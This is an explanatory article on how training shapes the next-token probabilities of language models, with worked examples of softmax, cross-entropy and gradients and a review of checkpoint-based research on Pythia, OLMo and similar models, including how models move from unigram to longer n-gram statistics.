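# How training explains the token probabilities that language models learn

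## What does it mean for a language model to learn token probabilities?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. After "so long and thanks for", a good model of English gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), Claude Shannon and, separately, the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge worked on this kind of prediction around 1950, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM later coined the term "language model". Today's large language models are neural networks that make the same kind of prediction. To produce a chatbot's reply, the system picks a next piece of text according to the probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

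A language model's token probabilities come from training rather than being set by hand. The network starts with random parameters, the numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. To explain why a model gives certain probabilities, researchers can study the finished network or the training process. Studying the process requires copies of the parameters saved during training, which most developers do not release. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them with fewer than about 13 billion parameters. The largest current models have many trillions, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and it is mostly unknown how well the findings apply to models that large.

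Language models predict tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are often split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the twelve German words of an Einstein title become 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more, and each prediction assigns a probability to every token on the list, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

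### From scores to probabilities

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to 1. If z_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

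$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all four would leave the probabilities exactly as they are.

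Suppose the text in fact continues with "all". The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln 0.443, or about 0.81. Had the next word been "that", the surprisal would have been 2.51. A token that the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and as the probability approaches zero the surprisal grows without limit, so confident mistakes are by far the most expensive. Averaging the surprisal over every token in a stretch of T predictions gives the cross-entropy loss, the number that pretraining pushes down:

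$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A network with a 50,000-token vocabulary that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

### One correction, with numbers

To lower the loss, the training procedure computes a gradient: the rate at which the loss rises as a given quantity rises. For the logits the result is unusually simple. With a single correct token c, the loss on one prediction is −z_c plus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and differentiating that expression gives

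$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) contains the short derivation. In words, the gradient is the model's probability minus 1 for the token that came next, and the model's probability minus 0 for every token that did not.

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the current value. The table shows one such step applied directly to the four logits, with a step size of 1 to make the change easy to see.

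| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (correct) | 1.200 | 0.443 | −0.557 | 1.757 | 0.638 |
| the | 0.900 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.195 |
| your | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.148 | −0.048 | 0.105 |
| that | −0.500 | 0.081 | 0.081 | −0.581 | 0.062 |

The loss on this prediction falls from 0.81 to 0.45. The gradients sum to zero, so the logit of "all" rises by as much as the other three logits fall combined. Each wrong token's logit falls in proportion to the probability the token had, so the logit of "the" drops about four times as far as that of "that". The size of the correction depends on how wrong the model was. If "all" had had a probability of 0.99, its logit would have risen by only 0.01.

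### The network behind the logits

Actual training changes logits only indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produce them. In nearly all large language models, those weights belong to a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture. A transformer first replaces each input token with a vector (a list of numbers) from its embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe both as adding their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The final part of the transformer is the output layer, which holds another vector for each token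 in the vocabulary. The logit of "all" is the dot product of the output vector for "all" and the final state of the residual stream, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

The correction in the table travels backwards through the same parts. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) shows that, in the first step, the gradient for a token's output vector is that token's logit gradient times the final state. Gradient descent therefore moves the output vector for "all" towards the state that "so long and thanks for" produced, and moves the other tokens' vectors away from it. Backpropagation then carries the correction back, layer by layer, to the embeddings. Because contexts share weights, the update also raises the logit of "all" in any other context whose final state is similar, whereas updating a table of counts for one context leaves the others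 unchanged.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this procedure over a large body of text. Much of the research uses Pythia, a suite of open models released in 2023 with tens of millions to 12 billion parameters. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) reports that a Pythia run makes 143,000 updates, each from a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion predictions. The context for each prediction is always the real text, regardless of what the model predicted earlier. The developers periodically saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. After pretraining, developers train commercial models further to follow instructions and match human preferences, which changes the probabilities again.

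### The frequencies that minimise the loss

A single update pushes the model towards one token, but the same context may recur with different continuations. For example, "so long and thanks for" might occur ten times in a corpus, followed seven times by "all" and three times by "the". If the model gives "all" a probability of p, each of the seven occurrences contributes a gradient of p − 1 to the logit of "all", and each of the other three contributes p. The total is 10p − 7, so the pushes cancel when p is 0.7, the observed frequency of "all" in this context.

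The loss is not zero there. With a 70/30 split, even a perfect match leaves an average surprisal of 0.61, the entropy of the split, while a model that gave each word 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. The extra 0.08 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is never negative and vanishes only when the two coincide. Cross-entropy always breaks down into these two parts, as a proof in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) sets out, and the model can reduce only the second. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) treats a whole corpus in this way, as a list of distinct contexts, each with its own observed distribution of next tokens. Izzo calls that target the empirical next-token distribution and computes it by counting:

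$$p(x_{k+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_k) = \frac{\text{count}(x_1,\dots,x_{k+1})}{\text{count}(x_1,\dots,x_k)}$$

A model free to represent any function of its input would reach its lowest possible training loss by reproducing these ratios exactly.

An n-gram probability is the probability of a token given only the n − 1 tokens before it. Researchers use these probabilities as a reference for measuring what a network has learned at each point in training. Consider an invented corpus of sixteen tokens, counting full stops: "the cat sat . a cat ran . the dog ran . the cat sat ." The unigram probability ignores context. "Sat" occurs twice, so its unigram probability is 2/16, or 0.125. The bigram probability conditions on one preceding token. "Cat" occurs three times and "sat" follows it twice, so the bigram probability of "sat" after "cat" is 2/3. The trigram probability conditions on two preceding tokens.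 "Sat" follows "the cat" both times it occurs, so the probability rises to 2/2, or 1, though this estimate is based on only two observations.

### Why the target does not settle what a model does

Counting also fails when a context never appears in the corpus. The invented corpus does not contain "a dog", so the trigram probability of any word after "a dog" is zero divided by zero. A human reader would still guess "ran" or "sat" by treating "a dog" as similar to "the dog" and "a cat".

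Real corpora are far larger, but so is the number of possible contexts. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) found that nearly every context in ordinary batches of web text is unique. Izzo estimates that a string of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to occur more than once in the training corpus, and only about 1 per cent of the positions in a 2,048-token passage have a context shorter than 20 tokens. At the other positions, the empirical distribution usually assigns probability 1 to the single token that followed. A model that matched this distribution would have memorised the corpus and would have no basis for predicting new text.

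Trained models match the empirical distribution closely on some strings and poorly on others. Izzo compared the two for Pythia models, using strings from the training data sampled to include short, long, rare and frequent ones. He measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The match was almost perfect on about a fifth of the sample, with a distance of at most 0.0056. Many of these strings were code boilerplate or page templates that recur thousands or millions of times with a single continuation. The match was very poor on strings such as "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs once in the corpus. The 12-billion-parameter model was about as uncertain as if it had spread its probability evenly over 470 tokens, and it gave almost no probability to the word that followed. This is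 a large error under the training objective, though it is also the sensible prediction.

Rarity does not explain all of the mismatches. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model tended to fit worst on those with many possible continuations, even though their counts are reliable. The output layer may be a cause, since it must compute all the logits as dot products of vectors with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Izzo tested this by fitting freely chosen vectors with the same number of dimensions to the observed frequencies. These vectors fit much more closely than any of the trained models, so the output layer's size was not the main obstacle on this sample of roughly 84,000 strings.

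Different sets of weights can also give the same loss. For example, reordering the units inside a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Models with the same loss can also behave differently, because the loss is an average and their errors can fall on different contexts. Izzo also compared training runs that shared an architecture and a corpus but differed in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. At 70 million parameters, separate runs differed from each other, on average, by more than the model differed from the corpus frequencies. In the two larger models compared, the difference between runs was smaller than the difference from the corpus frequencies. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which random variation near the point where an ability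 emerges led to distinct groups of models that generalised differently and relied on different mechanisms.

### Two questions about one probability

Suppose a trained model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for". Researchers can study how the model's weights produce this probability by identifying which attention heads carry forward information from which earlier words, and which components raise the logit of "all" above that of "the". This is inference-time analysis, the study of a model whose weights stay fixed. Researchers feed in text, record the internal vectors, alter some of them and observe how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that most of it treats a trained model as static.

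One can also ask why training produced these weights when others would have given about the same loss. The answer depends on facts outside the finished network: the data and their order, the starting weights, the update rule and the states the model passed through. Researchers can test an answer by changing one of these and training again. Biderman and colleagues also distinguish what computations a model performs from why those computations developed. They object that most work on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a computation, addresses only the first question. Researchers disagree about whether a complete answer to the first question would leave anything for the second to explain.

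## How can a model be studied while it is being trained?

Researchers usually study training afterward, by repeating one measurement on each checkpoint the developer saved, such as the probability of "all" after "so long and thanks for". The resulting sequence is a training trajectory. If the probability is 0.02 at one checkpoint and 0.40 at the next, the updates between them raised it, and a researcher with the training data can look up which text the model was trained on in that interval.

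The developers of the leading closed models generally keep all their weights private, including checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 publish the finished weights but not the training data or intermediate checkpoints. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes intermediate pretraining checkpoints as "relatively rare". Only a few developers publish fully open releases, which include the weights, data, code and checkpoints.

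### Suites with saved checkpoints

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with a suite of models in eight sizes, the smallest with 70 million parameters. The suite now extends down to 14 million. Its developers saved 154 checkpoints per model: the starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to the end of the run. Every size received the same text in the same order, and a script reconstructs the contents of each batch, so researchers can compare small and large models trained on exactly the same passages. The developers gave larger models smaller learning rates (the step size of the updates), so the models differ in more than size. They also trained a second copy of each of the eight models on the same corpus with near-duplicate documents removed, which lets researchers vary the amount of repetition in the data.

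The original suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches. The training code shuffles documents before cutting them into fixed-length passages, so the passages also differ between seeds. Comparing these runs can show how much a result varies by chance, but it cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order.

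Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) varied the architecture instead. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they trained the Parc models, 18 small networks made up of six transformers with Pythia's design, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV process text without the transformer's attention heads. For each of six seeds, one network of each architecture received the same sequences at the same steps. If all three develop in the same way, attention cannot explain how they develop. The runs are short, with 73 checkpoints over 4,000 steps. Each covers about 2.1 billion tokens, as many as a Pythia model processes in its first 1,000 steps.

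Larger models come mainly from two projects. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, develops the OLMo series. *OLMo* (2024) announced more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for finding the data used at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept the series fully open. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the third generation, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the models go through a shorter stage with more mathematics and code, and another with long documents. The release includes the data and intermediate checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can investigate whether a change in a model came from the general text or the later specialised material.

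The other project, *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), released 360 checkpoints of Amber, an English model, and 143 of CrystalCoder, which also learned from code. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. The release includes optimiser states, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust its steps. With these, a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint much as the original run would have continued. *LLM360 K2* (2025) extended the approach to a model with 65 billion parameters. Repeating the training of such large models with a different random seed is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that producing their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent.

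### Scoring the same text

A simple way to compare checkpoints is to give each one the same text and record the surprisal of every token. The text should be held out, meaning absent from the training data. Otherwise a probability may rise because the model has memorised the passage. Michaelov and colleagues collected more than 150,000 words in sentences from the web and excluded any sentences they found in the training corpora. They also kept only words that form a single token in every model's vocabulary, because a model that splits a word into two tokens makes two predictions for it instead of one.

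Researchers can tell from scores on held-out text when a model's predictions changed, but not why. Comparing the predictions with simpler statistics helps explain the change only if those statistics are distinct from one another. For example, Michaelov and colleagues used word vectors trained on a large web crawl to measure how close each word's meaning was to its context. This measure's correlation with the models' log-probabilities peaked at roughly the same time as word frequency's did. However, the measure also had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with log frequency, so some of its apparent influence may have been due to word frequency.

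There is a further complication inside the network. Training changes both of the vectors whose dot product is a token's logit: the final state, h, and the token's output vector, w. Between two checkpoints, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta z = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

Suppose the state h and the output vector w each had only one entry. If h grew from 1 to 2 and w from 1 to 3, the logit, which is their product, would rise by 5, from 1 to 6. Of that increase, 1 comes from the change in h alone, 2 from the change in w alone, and 2 from both changing together. The logits alone are not enough to calculate this split.

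He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, showed that changes in a model's output layer affect the dates researchers assign to learning. They took the final state that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model produced at step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own output layer gave "is" a higher logit than "are", but the finished model's output layer, applied to the same state, gave "are" the higher logit. The state already carried information that favoured the plural verb, but the output layer had not yet learned to use it. Using a crosscoder, a tool that describes many checkpoints with one shared set of features, they found that Pythia's output layer reorganises mostly between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. Many published dates for new abilities also fall early in training, and some may record a change in the output layer.

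### Distance from a reference distribution

Surprisal uses only the probability of the token that came next. To compare a model's whole distribution with a reference, such as the bigram probabilities of the corpus, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the reference and Q is the checkpoint's distribution, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In the invented corpus of sixteen tokens, "cat" was followed by "sat" two-thirds of the time and by "ran" one-third of the time. Suppose three successive checkpoints predict the word after "the cat". The first assigns each verb a probability of 0.5, so its divergence from the bigram distribution is ⅔ ln(0.667/0.5) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.5), or about 0.057. The second matches the bigram probabilities exactly, so its divergence is zero. The third assigns 0.9 to "sat" and 0.1 to "ran", which raises the divergence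 to 0.201, but it predicts best of the three because "sat" always follows "the cat" in that corpus. A model's predictions can therefore improve as they move away from a simple reference distribution. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Pythia's divergence from unigram and bigram distributions first fell and then rose during training.

Swapping P and Q changes the last checkpoint's divergence from 0.201 to 0.150. The divergence is infinite if the distribution in the denominator gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the other. Raw n-gram counts contain many zeros, so a researcher has to smooth them before using them in the denominator. Even a divergence of zero shows only that the outputs match, because a network may produce the bigram distribution by a computation quite unlike looking up pairs of words.

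### Probes and their controls

To find out what information a model's internal vectors, or activations, contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a noun is plural. They train a new probe at each checkpoint and plot its accuracy. High accuracy means that the property can be read from the activations. Kendiukhov (2025) stresses in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that this doesn't show whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

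A probe can also succeed by memorising. If the activations only distinguish one word from another, the probe can still learn for itself that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular. A control task estimates how much the probe memorises. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) gave every word form a random label and trained an identical probe to predict it. Random labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can learn them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

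Li and Subramani's results from training show that a probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own. One of their probes had to identify a word's lemma, its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, lemma accuracy tended to fall as training went on, but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on random ones, gradually rose. Accuracy on the random labels must therefore have fallen even further. In a made-up example, real accuracy might drop from 0.90 to 0.80 while control accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.65, which raises selectivity from 0.05 to 0.15. Someone who saw only the drop in real accuracy might conclude that the models were losing information about the words in their input. Li and Subramani suggest that the models move away from the surface identity of words as training continues,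 which makes any word-by-word lookup harder, including the lookup that had helped the lemma probe.

The opposite mistake is possible with inflection, the grammatical form of a word, such as plural or past tense. Accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints, which for Pythia started at step 1. After one update, a network can hardly have learned English grammar, so the early accuracy probably came from the probe. The quick rise in selectivity over the first few checkpoints is better evidence that the model was learning.

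More powerful probes do not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, lemma accuracy generally went up and selectivity went down. He et al. used additional controls, including a probe on the untrained network and another that received only the prompt's tokens. If either does as well as the main probe, the result provides little evidence about what training added.

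### Removing and replacing parts

Intervening on a component can show whether the model uses it. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and measure how much the prediction worsens. A large decline suggests that the prediction depended on the head, but a small one is harder to interpret because another head may do the same job. Setting an output to zero can also create an internal state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers instead replace the output with the one the component produces on a different input.

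Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example adapted from Kendiukhov, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the output of one component. The model then reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the prediction switches from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries enough information to change the answer.

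Repeating such tests at every checkpoint shows when a component begins to matter and whether it continues to. The researcher has to search all the components each time, because the head that does a job at step 5,000 may not be the one that does it at step 100,000. Testing more checkpoints still can't show whether later training needed a head to build something else, because ablating the head at step 5,000 only tests whether the model at that step needs it to make a prediction.

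To test whether some part of training causes an effect, researchers have to change that part and train again. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training for Pythia models with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. Another team, He and colleagues, trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, changing only the learning rate of the output layer. A higher rate made the output layer develop earlier, and the models began to express the information in their states sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The learning rate must have caused the difference because everything else was equal, though they trained each model only once.

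Other measurements examine how the loss changes around a checkpoint's weights. The local learning coefficient, for example, estimates how freely those weights can vary before the loss rises.

### Gaps between checkpoints

A trajectory does not show what happened between its checkpoints. If a model scores 10 per cent on a skill at step 1,000 and 90 per cent at step 2,000, the skill may have improved steadily or appeared within 50 steps. A decline and recovery between two checkpoints would not appear in the trajectory.

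The problem is worst early in training, when models change fastest. The output-layer reorganisation that He and colleagues found in Pythia happens roughly between steps 512 and 1,600. Even Pythia, which has many early checkpoints, has only two in that range, at steps 512 and 1,000. The first OLMo release has none between the starting weights and step 1,000. Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints to save computation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 per model, roughly one for every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 training steps for a Pythia model. Checkpoints that far apart are suitable for studying the order in which models acquire skills over a long run, but they cannot show how abruptly an early skill appeared.

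### Unrepresentative seeds

Most runs at a given size resemble one another. Among the ten 410-million-parameter runs in PolyPythias, however, van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers, seeds 3 and 4. Both had sudden loss spikes and drops in performance, and finished with unusually poor scores. A researcher who had only seed 3 might have described the collapse as a normal stage of learning. The outliers' weight statistics began to diverge from those of the other runs well before their scores did.

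Runs with similar average accuracy can also give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onwards, runs that differed only in seed had a kappa of around 0.5, even though their accuracy was generally close. A single seed may therefore be a poor guide to the probability of a particular token, even if it is a fair guide to the average curve.

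### Thresholds that create or hide jumps

A model's token predictions can improve steadily during training while its probability of giving a fully correct answer rises mostly near the end. Suppose the model must produce a five-token answer with no mistakes, and its probability of getting each token right, given the tokens before it, rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a fully correct answer is the fifth power of that number, so it rises from 0.03 to 0.59. It is still only 0.17 when the per-token probability reaches 0.7, halfway through its rise.

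Thresholds can also hide progress. If the probability of the correct word rises from 0.001 to 0.40 while a wrong word stays at 0.45, a test that counts only the model's top choice shows no improvement. A small further rise, to above 0.45, can then change the test result from wrong to right.

Researchers disagree about how many reported jumps arise in this way. According to Kendiukhov, some argue that sudden abilities are a "mirage" produced by measures such as accuracy, while others have found sharp changes even with continuous measures. Plotting probability alongside accuracy at least shows whether a jump depends on the threshold. A jump can also occur while the average loss falls smoothly, so some researchers plot separate loss curves for different groups of tokens.

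### Checkpoints and shorter runs

A checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run may differ from a model trained on only 40 billion tokens. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. They scored all four on a set of multiple-choice language tasks, then fine-tuned each one on 100,000 mathematics questions with answers and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The table gives the percentage correct on the language tasks and the percentage of mathematics problems solved in a single attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

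| Model | Language tasks | MATH level 1 (1 / 16 attempts) | MATH level 2 (1 / 16 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 / 17.85 | 3.36 / 15.10 |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 / 11.44 | 1.90 / 12.64 |
| 40B tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 / 17.96 | 3.36 / 14.88 |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 / 9.38 | 2.68 / 8.72 |

The checkpoints were less than half a percentage point behind on the language tasks, but the gap was much larger after fine-tuning. With 16 attempts, the complete 40-billion-token run solved nearly twice as many level 1 problems as the checkpoint. The single-attempt scores are all so low that the differences between them mean little.

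Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run, so the last updates are small. A complete 40-billion-token run has gone through that whole decline, but after 40 billion tokens the longer run is only a quarter of the way through its schedule and its updates are still large. The checkpoint is still valid for studying the longer run at that point, but it is a poor substitute for the final model from a completed shorter run.

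The learning rate schedule can also affect trajectories within a single run. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the models' representations shifted between successive checkpoints. The shift peaked at about step 2,000, near the point where the learning rate is highest, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. A model's internal structure may therefore appear to settle late in training partly because the updates have become too small to change it much.

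## In what order does a model learn which words are likely?

Early in training, language models learn how common each word is, so they give "the" a high probability in almost any context. Their predictions then start to resemble bigram probabilities, which depend on only the previous word, and later resemble probabilities based on longer sequences of words.

The text that models generate changes in a similar way. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had them continue short pieces of text at different points in training. Before training, a model continued "This is" with unrelated fragments such as "gush liqueur Defense trophies". After 100 steps, it produced a row of commas, and 99.8 per cent of the tokens in all the continuations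 were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models usually wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

The sampling method exaggerates these stages. Chang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which raises every probability to the power of 1/0.3 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes a token that is ten times as likely as another more than 2,000 times as likely, so a model that gave "the" and commas only modest probabilities could still produce almost nothing else. To see how the probabilities themselves change, researchers compare them directly with n-gram probabilities.

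### From single words to longer sequences

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2016), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei saw early signs of this order in an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked each word's average surprisal across all its occurrences during training. The models learned frequent words first, and their predictions approached unigram probabilities, then bigram probabilities. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2022), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues found that models with different architectures, starting weights and data orders acquired grammatical generalisations in similar stages. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, compared Pythia's whole output distribution with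 unigram and bigram distributions. As mentioned earlier, the divergence first fell and then rose.

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to 5-grams and to individual tokens in context. Their five runs differed in starting weights and data order, and each went through a corpus of 5.1 billion tokens more than six times. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, about 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end, so they had many measurements from the period of fastest change. At every checkpoint they recorded the surprisal of one million tokens from text outside the training data and calculated how strongly these surprisals correlated with those of n-gram models. The correlation with unigrams peaked first, at around step 1,000, followed by the correlations with 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams, in that order.

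### The same order in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered 1,418 model instances, each a single checkpoint from one training run. These included Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, eight GPT-2 models trained by a Stanford project, and the 18 small Parc models, which have transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, and the others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the main analysis, the researchers took about 78,000 of their held-out sentences, cut each one off before a randomly chosen word, and recorded the log-probability each model assigned to that word.

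They computed n-gram probabilities for the same words from counts in each model's own training corpus. Many five-word sequences never occur even in a corpus of that size, so they used a method called Stupid Backoff. If the full sequence occurs, the method uses the ordinary ratio of counts. Otherwise, it drops the earliest word of the context, repeats the calculation with the shorter sequence, and multiplies the result by 0.4. In the earlier invented corpus of sixteen tokens, "a dog ran" never occurs, but "ran" follows "dog" the only time "dog" appears, so "ran" after "a dog" scores 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. "Sat" never follows "dog", so the method drops both context words and scores it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.02. The scores for all the words after "a dog" add up to only 0.54, so they are not true probabilities, but they are adequate for calculating correlations.

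In every group of models, the correlation between the models' probabilities and n-gram probabilities peaked first for unigrams, then for each longer n-gram in turn, up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models. By the end of training, small models correlated with 5-grams almost as strongly as large ones did, but they remained more strongly correlated with unigrams and bigrams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to move away from these simpler statistics.

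The Parc models developed almost identically across all three architectures. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared an architecture. The order therefore cannot depend on attention heads, which Mamba and RWKV do not have. Michaelov and colleagues propose that the order comes mainly from the task of predicting the next word. The comparison covers only models with at most 169 million parameters and only the early part of a normal training run.

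The timing varied much more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the changes earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally reached each stage in fewer steps than Pythia did, even though each step covered only a quarter as many tokens, so the amount of text processed does not explain the timing.

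### What "98 per cent of the variance" means

N-gram probabilities of different lengths are themselves correlated, because a common word also tends to be common after any particular phrase. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

$$\ln p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_2 \ln p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_3 s$$

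Here s is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, measured with word vectors. The researchers put all the variables on a common scale, so the size of each coefficient shows how strongly the model's log-probabilities vary with that predictor when the other two stay fixed.

The coefficients went through three phases. At first, the unigram coefficient rose sharply from about zero while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose steeply. Finally, both levelled off. The similarity coefficient became positive early and stayed positive, so the models favoured words related in meaning to the context more than the two n-gram measures could account for. The coefficient followed a similar course with a second set of word vectors, trained on Wikipedia, which had a correlation of only about 0.35 with log frequency.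 This helps with the problem described earlier, that the other set largely tracked word frequency.

Michaelov and colleagues report that the three predictors explain "up to 98%" of the variance. This figure is an R², the share of the variation between words that the regression reproduces. If the models' log-probabilities had a variance of 10 across the test words and the regression's errors had a variance of 0.2, R² would be 0.98. R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, when the unigram coefficient was highest. At that point the model was predicting mostly from word frequency, so a regression that includes word frequency should fit well.

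The fit then fell sharply as the models came to use more context. It levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and never fell below 0.5 even in the largest models, so up to half of the variation may remain unexplained for a well-trained large model. The fit fell most in the largest Pythia models, which were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Some of the unexplained variation therefore probably reflects useful knowledge that short word sequences do not capture. The variation can't come from the models' use of long-document context, because each test context was only the beginning of a sentence.

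Unigram frequency kept a positive coefficient to the end of training, which Michaelov and colleagues interpret as a lasting bias towards common words. The coefficient could also be positive because word frequency partly makes up for errors in the 5-gram scores, which are unreliable for rare sequences. The test words were all single tokens and none began with a capital letter, so the results provide little evidence about names and rare technical terms, which are some of the hardest cases.

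### A match with n-grams is not a mechanism

Neither a high correlation with n-gram probabilities nor a low divergence from them shows that a model computes them. Any good predictor of English will correlate with 5-gram probabilities, because both reflect which words tend to follow which. The unigram stage is more informative because word frequency alone is a poor guide to the next word, so a model whose predictions closely match word frequencies can hardly be using much context.

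Log-probabilities can be perfectly correlated even when the probabilities differ greatly. Suppose a model gives three words log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3, while their unigram log-probabilities are −2, −4 and −6. The correlation is 1, but the model gives the last word a probability of 0.050, while its unigram probability is 0.002.

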